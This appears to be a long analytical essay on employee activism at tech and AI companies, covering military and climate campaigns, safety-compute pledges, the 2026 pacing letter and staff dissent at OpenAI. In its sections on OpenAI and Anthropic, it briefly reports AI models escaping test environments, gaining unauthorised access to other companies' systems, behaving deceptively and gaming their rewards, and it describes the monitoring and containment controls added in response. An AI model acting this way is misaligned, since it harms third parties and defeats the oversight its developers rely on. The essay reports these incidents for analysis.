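A week after the announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

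By the end of 2022, Google had a share in a later Pentagon cloud contract. In April 2024, it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In February 2025, it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after making it.

Google had also made another campaign harder to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that managers closed many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network. She says layoffs across the industry have weakened employees too.

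### Amazon employees ask for a climate plan

Amazon's employees came closer than the others to proposing a positive plan. In late 2018 a group of them who owned shares through their jobs filed a resolution asking the company to publish a plan for dealing with climate change. In April 2019 the group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues eventually signed. They wanted public targets, an end to the company's use of fossil fuels, and no more custom cloud services to help oil companies find and extract oil.

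Amazon's board opposed the resolution, which failed in May 2019 with about 30 percent of the vote. In September, more than 1,500 employees pledged to walk out on the 20th, now demanding zero emissions by 2030. The day before the walkout, the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, announced the Climate Pledge and said Amazon would reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, run on renewable electricity by 2030 and buy 100,000 electric delivery vans. He refused to stop serving oil companies.

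Amazon had already been moving in this direction, although the timing of the announcement suggests that the employees forced it. In 2014 Amazon set a long-term goal of using only renewable electricity, and in February 2019 it invested in Rivian, which would make the vans. Managers would probably have bought many of the vans and much of the electricity anyway. The employees may well deserve credit for the 2040 date and for making the commitment larger and earlier, but only Amazon's internal records could show how much difference they made.

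Amazon did spend the money, and it had tens of thousands of the vans on the road by 2025. It also reported that its purchases of renewable electricity had matched its consumption in 2023, seven years early, though the employees' group disputed how it had counted. The company's reported emissions rose by a third, from about 51 million tonnes in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024. Its sales more than doubled over the same period, so emissions per dollar of sales fell by roughly 40 percent. That is a real change in how Amazon operates, but the employees had asked for total emissions to fall to zero.

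In 2020 Amazon fired two of the group's leaders, and it later settled a federal labour case over the dismissals. The group survived, and more than 1,000 employees signed a new letter warning that Amazon's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, so the company's newest investments work against its climate target.

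### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees formed No Azure for Apartheid in 2024 to end the company's contracts with the Israeli military, which used its Azure cloud service. More than 1,500 people signed the group's petition. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil for Gaza at its headquarters, and in the spring of 2025 it fired others who had interrupted company events. That May it announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

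On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft ordered a new review by outside lawyers. Later that month protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

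Smith thanked the Guardian rather than the protesters. Having just fired protesters, he had an obvious reason not to credit them, but the Guardian's article probably was the main cause of the cut-off, because more than a year of petitions and disruption had not produced one before it appeared. The employees had helped to make the contracts a public issue, and the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. The cut-off had little practical effect, since the unit had reportedly already moved its data elsewhere and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

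In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human-rights checks on security contracts and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet (אדלסון, 2026). A few days earlier, employees had protested at the company's Build conference for the third year in a row (*NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID*, The Arab Daily News, 2026). That protest is unlikely to have caused the new checks, which came out of a review that began in August 2025. The campaign's organisers still call for a complete break (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, KIRO 7, 2026).

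### Letters about military AI in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI developers let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's managers refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products.

Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this tactic would work only if employees didn't know their counterparts' position. The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 by 10 March.

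OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February. After resistance from employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept the contract.

Google took two months longer. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by the research scientist Alex Turner (2026), describes in unusual detail what employees tried in that time. Turner thought Google might listen to one irreplaceable executive even though it would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers who resigned, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner recalls that about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

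Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, he proposes that a company require human control over each decision to use force and forbid AI profiling of people not already under investigation. A seven-person body, with four members from AI research, would check sensitive contracts, usually within ten business days. It could not block a contract, but the company would have to tell its AI staff each year how often the chief executive had overruled the body's findings.

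The plan was deliberately modest, and Turner had included some clauses he expected to bargain away. On 1 April he sent a message to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. They had not evaluated it when reporters revealed on 27 April that Google had signed. More than 600 employees had just asked Pichai to refuse, and that number later reached about 1,000.

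According to Nolan's article, the contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and that OpenAI's terms appeared stronger. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

The employees did have some effect on the Pentagon. Dean and other researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the New York Times reported in March that this, together with the memory of Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to depend on Google. That may have delayed the deal, but it evidently didn't persuade Google's leaders to refuse it. Nothing public shows that Dean threatened to leave over the deal. He did leave Google that summer, after Pichai had tried to keep him, but Turner acknowledges that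 no public information links his departure to the contract.

Turner and others resigned, including Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who objected to the company's work for the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Some of those who stayed are trying to gain a formal say through a union. In May 2026 Google DeepMind declined to recognise two unions voluntarily in Britain but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 people in London could be covered and that organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.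 Recognition would not by itself give them that right, and the company described the unions' request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday.

### Is stopping a contract easier than redirecting money?

Most of these campaigns included something for the firm to stop and something for it to start.

| Campaign | Asked the firm to stop | Asked the firm to start | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
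| Polaroid | All business in South Africa | Giving its profits there to liberation groups | Ended direct government sales and funded education in 1971, then left in 1977 |
| Google, Maven | One military AI contract | A policy against building warfare technology | Let the contract lapse and made a narrower pledge, which it later removed |
| Amazon, climate | Custom cloud services for oil companies | A plan to reach zero emissions | Kept the oil work, promised net zero by 2040 and bought electric vans |
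| Microsoft, Israel | All contracts with the Israeli military | Publishing its ties to that military | Cut off some services to one unit |
| Google, Pentagon | Classified military AI work | Turner's review body | Signed the contract |

For a campaign, stopping one contract has practical advantages over redirecting investment. An executive can stop a contract with a single decision, and outsiders can usually check whether it happened. Redirecting investment takes a new decision every budget year, and managers can relabel old spending to look new. Maven and the cut-off at Microsoft both fit this explanation well.

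Amazon does not fit this pattern. Bezos refused to give up the oil contracts but agreed to spend money on vans and electricity, probably because the vans suited Amazon's existing plans, while Amazon wanted to keep the oil companies as cloud customers. Cost to the firm explains all five results better than whether employees asked it to stop something or start something. Managers gave up small, separable pieces of business, and they funded new work when they already had other reasons to want it. Even in 2026, Google apparently dropped a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review, while keeping the much broader agreement that covers any lawful use.

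Amazon's investment has also lasted better than Google's promise. A company that has bought thousands of vans will keep driving them after its managers lose interest in the cause, whereas Google could drop its promise by editing a web page. But this is a single case, and chips are much easier than vans to switch to other uses.

### What researchers got right about employees' power

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns and attributed their successes to AI researchers' shared culture and the bargaining power that came from a shortage of them. He considered both crucial to future activism. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relies on his explanation and cites Maven as an example of employees' influence.

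Google has since withdrawn the weapons pledge and signed a much broader military agreement than Maven. Employee opposition was also much smaller the second time. About 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, or nearly 5 percent, signed the Maven letter. The 1,000 or so who opposed the 2026 deal were about half of one percent of nearly 200,000 employees. The drop doesn't prove that the shared culture is gone, because a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal or the letter.

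Belfield's point about scarcity still holds for a few people at the top, as Pichai's attempt to keep Dean suggests, but it holds less well for ordinary engineers, whom companies now hope to replace partly with AI. Scarce employees also have leverage only if they are prepared to use it. Neither of Belfield's two conditions covers the customer's power to retaliate, which mattered a great deal in 2026. Google could leave Maven in 2018 without serious punishment, but by 2026 its leaders had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and some competitors had already accepted similar terms.

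*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, considers why employees should have a say at all. It describes a process in which somebody identifies a harm, somebody with authority decides what to do about it, and the firm responds. Workers claim a part in this process on three grounds: the system affects them, they made it, or they know from close experience how it behaves.

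The Microsoft case supports the claim about knowledge, since reporters needed leaked documents and inside sources to show what was on Azure. Classified work weakens the claim considerably, because Google's engineers cannot see what the Pentagon does with their models on a secret network, and Google may not know either. Employees may therefore never be able to identify a harm there. They would have to object to the terms of a contract before anyone had used the models under it, as Turner tried to do.

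## Staff pressure on compute and the pace of development at AI companies

Employees who want an AI developer to do more safety work rarely know how much it already does, whereas employees who object to a military contract can usually find out whether their company has signed it.

### What developers reveal about safety spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the share of their staff or compute that goes to safety work, but outsiders can make a rough estimate for staff by counting specialists. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, many of them at universities and non-profits. Even if all 600 had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 2 percent of the roughly 26,000 people who named one of the three as their employer on LinkedIn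 in July 2026. This count leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on security or monitoring, so the share of staff effort that goes to safety may be somewhat higher than this suggests.

Compute is harder to estimate, and no outsider has a reliable figure. In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, a third of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion. None of the three developers has said it spends close to that share.

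In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed the running cost of a new monitoring system, and Anthropic disclosed how many product engineers it had moved to security and related work that spring. Neither company gave the totals needed to calculate those figures as a share of its spending.

### The pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team's goal was to work out within those four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research there.

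That was less generous than it sounded, because it was a fifth of a fixed amount of compute and OpenAI was growing fast. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later put its compute at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If OpenAI had secured only what it was running in 2023, a fifth of that would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of its 2025 compute.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to getting the 20 percent of compute it had been promised, according to about half a dozen people who knew its work and spoke to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had explained how the 20 percent would be divided between years, so OpenAI could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

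OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after only ten months. If the company meant to provide most of the promised compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The remaining researchers moved to other groups.

The team's formal position was much stronger than that of the Lucas stewards. Sutskever was on the board when OpenAI made the promise, and management had announced it publicly. But the team still had to ask the company's leaders for chips, which they also needed to run products. Sutskever lost most of his influence after November 2023, when he joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then changed his mind. Nobody outside the company could check how much compute the team received, and OpenAI faced no penalty for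 giving it less than promised. The pledge was a mostly symbolic concession, though the team did get some compute and published research with it.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The following week, on 28 July, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Guidelight co-founder Steven Adler used to work at OpenAI.

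The statement's signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then be too fast, they write, for anyone to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the means to slow everyone together do not exist yet. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." to control the speed of automated AI development.

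The signatories do not say what these tools would be. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that would let each company verify that its rivals had slowed down.

The number of signatures rose quickly. A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134, 267 of them anonymous, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* includes figures from Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

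| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn shows more than twice as many people at OpenAI as the 4,500 on the organisation chart published that month, and using the chart's number would raise the company's share to nearly 8 percent. The Google row, by contrast, uses too low a staff count. The count is far too small for the whole of Google, but some signatories work outside DeepMind, including one who handles security for media companies that use Google's cloud. Meta had 62 signatures in the copy of the list.

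The seniority of the signatories was more unusual than their number. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included four more Anthropic co-founders (Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are not among the executives at the top of the list, and Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was missing altogether.

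OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. This was easy because the signatories wanted tools from the government, not a budget from their employers. Lucas's managers would likewise probably have endorsed a request that the government study the future of aerospace. OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

### Critics of the statement

The statement's wording allowed people with very different views to sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy signed but opposed any stop, and Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

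Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the statement far too soft. He objected to the opening line, in which the signatories say that a much better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed in that way. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems began improving themselves.

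Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger but defended the wording, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures and fewer important ones. He is probably right about the signatures, but the vague wording also meant no company had to decide whether it agreed with Gao or McCoy.

Other critics opposed any preparation for a slowdown. Some called it a step towards international tyranny, and others suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect their profits. Many people in American politics also believe that a pause would give China an advantage. The fear of government power has some basis, because officials who could verify every large training run would learn a lot about who is using computers and for what. The objection about China is weaker against this request than against a pause, because the signatories wanted an international arrangement so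 that nobody would have to slow down alone.

### What OpenAI did next

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and before the statement appeared, OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the runs resume case by case.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the most serious level in the company's safety rules. On 18 August the company announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on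 hold.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller experiments and product work continued during the two-week pause, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, in which automated systems check what a model is doing and alert staff to signs of trouble. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning as well as when customers use the model.

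Suppose a training run uses 1,000 chip-hours to produce the model's output and 500 to update the model. Monitoring the output would add about 200 chip-hours, which would increase the run's compute by about 13 percent. The share of OpenAI's total compute that monitoring would use depends on how much work the system covers, which the company has not disclosed.

Even so, this was real reallocation, because OpenAI now monitors models with chips that could have trained or served them. OpenAI also gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to its new, more secure computing environments, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company as shifting resources towards safety. But OpenAI did not say how many people or chips it had shifted, or how it was using the chips set aside for the largest run in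 the meantime.

Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI set new safety and security requirements for the large run and restarted it on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Six days later, it released GPT-6 Astra. The company said it had built the model on its largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

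OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in late September. On 20 September an internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

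Shelving a nearly finished model costs more than a two-week pause, since OpenAI had already paid to train the model. But OpenAI continued the series, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The monitoring has lasted longer than the pauses. In August, OpenAI required it for only some of the internal uses of its models that involved tools. By 18 November, it covered all of them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Three months is too short to show that the monitoring will continue through a budget round in which chips are scarce.

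### Why OpenAI slowed down

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. Roon, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement under that pseudonym, asked online whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI had also begun to describe its decisions as "pacing", the word the signatories had used.

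The order of events makes this explanation doubtful. OpenAI took its emergency measures before the statement came out. OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week pause, but it later described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause may also have begun before the statement. The signatories also had not asked any company to slow down.

Test results explain the August announcement better than staff pressure does. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. When the company's tests could not rule out that level for Astra, the rule gave managers a strong reason to act, whatever their staff were saying. But it did not force them to act, because OpenAI's leaders could reject their safety advisers' recommendations and were already rewriting the framework.

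Managers gave inconsistent accounts of the incident's role. They told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in the announcement they named it as one of the two developments behind their decision. The incident probably mattered a great deal, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk letting its models attack another business again.

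Political pressure was also growing. Just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also faced a voluntary federal review of new models, and the government had already made it delay GPT-5.6 that summer. But officials had intervened over who could use finished models, and no law is known to have required a pause in training. On 3 September, three state legislators called on the companies to set up a shared framework for pacing (New York State Assembly (2026)), too late to have influenced the August pause.

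The best case for staff influence rests mainly on the risk of resignations, not on the statement. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that without a pause even more researchers would have left OpenAI, which had just lost several senior safety staff. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. If managers expected resignations, their employees had leverage without organising. But Freedman and Shipper are both outsiders, and no internal record shows that managers reasoned this way.

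The incident and the test results were probably enough to cause some pause. Staff may have made it longer or more public, but they cannot have added much time, because OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

Pachocki and Chen ran the research that OpenAI paused, and both had signed the statement. They probably signed it and supported the pause because the same events had alarmed them. Jain's part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was similar. She wanted the industry to be able to slow down, but she spoke as head of safety and had test results that fell short of the company's own standards. Her position and those results gave her far more influence over that release than her signature did.

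### Anthropic's position in August and its steps by September

Anthropic was more reluctant than OpenAI to admit that it needed to slow down. In February it had dropped its promise to train a model only if it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. Kaplan said that stopping while competitors carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). He could sign the July statement without contradicting himself because the statement called for tools to slow everyone together.

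On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some training.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. Afterwards, it stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outside parties and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, under a new system that can block a model's attempt to escape.

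The dates suggest that the training pause was already under way when Anthropic published its risk report. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can pause training in some environments without pausing a whole model. But readers of the report in mid-August would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as usual. Axios reported the earlier argument alongside the later disclosure in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and noted that neither company was stopping.

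By September Anthropic was saying that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable system of coordinated pacing "as soon as possible". It mentioned the July statement, which it said many of its employees had signed, and promised to explain how it would contribute. OpenAI similarly said that month that it would work with other developers on shared standards, with or without government support. These commitments are closer than the pauses to what the signatories wanted, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to.

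The pauses also weaken the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described as a consensus among the people building AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their training for weeks without an agreement, and OpenAI still released a leading model soon afterwards. But the pauses were short and partial, and because they happened at about the same time, neither company gave its main rival much chance to get ahead. A company that stopped for six months would take a much bigger risk. Adler told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", rather than companies deciding case by case.

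### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic had begun a larger change in early April, before either the incidents or the statement. Its security team started directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features.

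This is the closest any frontier developer came to a conversion in 2026. Existing staff applied their skills to different work, and Anthropic could say what they had stopped doing. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its previous work, which made it harder for managers to end the effort early.

The engineers made up less than 3 percent of the company's headcount on LinkedIn. If each cost $600,000 a year, three months of their time cost about $22 million, a small sum for a company that spent nearly $10 billion in 2025. The reallocation was temporary by design, and most teams had met the conditions by early summer. Some of the work, such as reliability, also helps any software company keep its customers.

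Employees may deserve more credit for this than for the pauses. Anthropic says the security team acted "proactively" after seeing how quickly the company's use of AI agents was growing. But the team had a mandate from management, and Anthropic has not said who first proposed moving the engineers. The move would be a strong example of workforce influence if security engineers drafted the plan and persuaded reluctant executives to adopt it, but an ordinary management decision if executives wanted it from the start.

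Staff who monitor training also delayed work on the models themselves. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after finding signs that it had learned to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system for checking them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and put those back only after fixing them. Employees brought about these delays without a petition, by finding specific faults in their company's work.

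### No public plan with a budget

No employees of a frontier developer appear to have published a costed plan for moving staff or compute to safety work. Turner's framework at Google came closest in detail, but it had no compute budget. When signing the July statement, McCoy wrote that "we need to dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment", but did not say how much more or where it should come from. Employees may well have circulated more specific proposals inside the companies.

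Anyone drafting such a plan could start with OpenAI's monitoring figure. If the company spends $1 billion a year on inference that it does not yet monitor, extending the system to all of it would cost about $200 million. OpenAI does not publish how much of its inference is unmonitored, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly, but some of its employees could.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety, and that moving resources there would pay for itself because customers would trust the models more and use them more widely. This is plausible for work that makes today's products more reliable, but less convincing for research on controlling future systems, which may bring in no revenue for years. The resources that OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have moved in 2026 went mostly to security and monitoring, which also protect the companies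 from embarrassment and lawsuits. OpenAI said in August that it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but did not say how much.

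## Staff dissent, resignations and dismissals at AI companies

OpenAI's staff once forced their board to reverse its dismissal of the chief executive. The board removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, also signed. The board agreed to reinstate Altman on Tuesday night.

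### Why the 2023 petition worked

Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to believe, because few people can afford to give up a salary and everyone would prefer a colleague to go first. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, removed most of the risk by offering to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. Microsoft's chief executive also guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to follow them. According to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, this forced the board to act. The head of Salesforce, another software company, offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay immediately.

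Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, and that November an investment firm was arranging to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, nearly three times its value early that year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman and most of the researchers left.

Money probably wasn't the only motive, since the directors had barely explained their decision. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that staff had come to believe the company would collapse unless he returned at once, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. If she is right, the number of signatures overstates how many employees wanted him back.

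The petition is good evidence that staff can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that they can defeat a chief executive. Altman, the largest investor and nearly all the employees wanted the same thing, and the directors had no financial backing. Employees who wanted OpenAI to move a tenth of its compute to safety work would probably have to oppose Altman, and might lower the value of their own shares if the change delayed new products. No rival is likely to offer them all jobs to support that demand. OpenAI has also grown almost sixfold since the petition, so matching the proportion of staff who signed it would now take more than 4,000 signatures.

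The staff's victory also made it harder for anyone who might later want the board to overrule management. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and Hetzner describes the two new directors as more investor-friendly. The interim chief executive appointed by the old board said it had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. But that board had been willing to act against him, and its successors had just seen three directors lose their seats after doing so.

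### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Employees' shares gave them a reason to bring Altman back, and also gave OpenAI leverage over those who left. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

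The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same week the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back those shares and bore Altman's signature. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI was releasing former employees from their promises.

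On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

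The letter came too late to have caused OpenAI's most important concession. Most of the credit belongs to Kokotajlo's refusal, Piper's reporting and the company's need to recruit people who would now read their contracts carefully. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its existing anonymous hotline, and it does not appear to have accepted the last request. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it had been removing such clauses since 1 June, again before the letter. The letter probably had more effect on lawmakers who were considering whistleblower protections.

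Kokotajlo's refusal is still one of the successes in this history that required the least sacrifice. One person risked his own money, and hundreds of former employees became free to speak. But OpenAI gave up only a legal threat that looked terrible in public and that, by its own account, it had never carried out.

### The dispute over Leading the Future

In 2026 OpenAI's staff objected to the politics of the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and had given half of it by the summer. The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI.

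Employees also disliked some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. At a meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. One employee described the meeting as tense, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

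In a statement published on 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Brockman's support was personal, that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views. Lovely (2026) reported for Semafor, in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview that day. The preview suggests that managers saw staff as an important audience for the statement.

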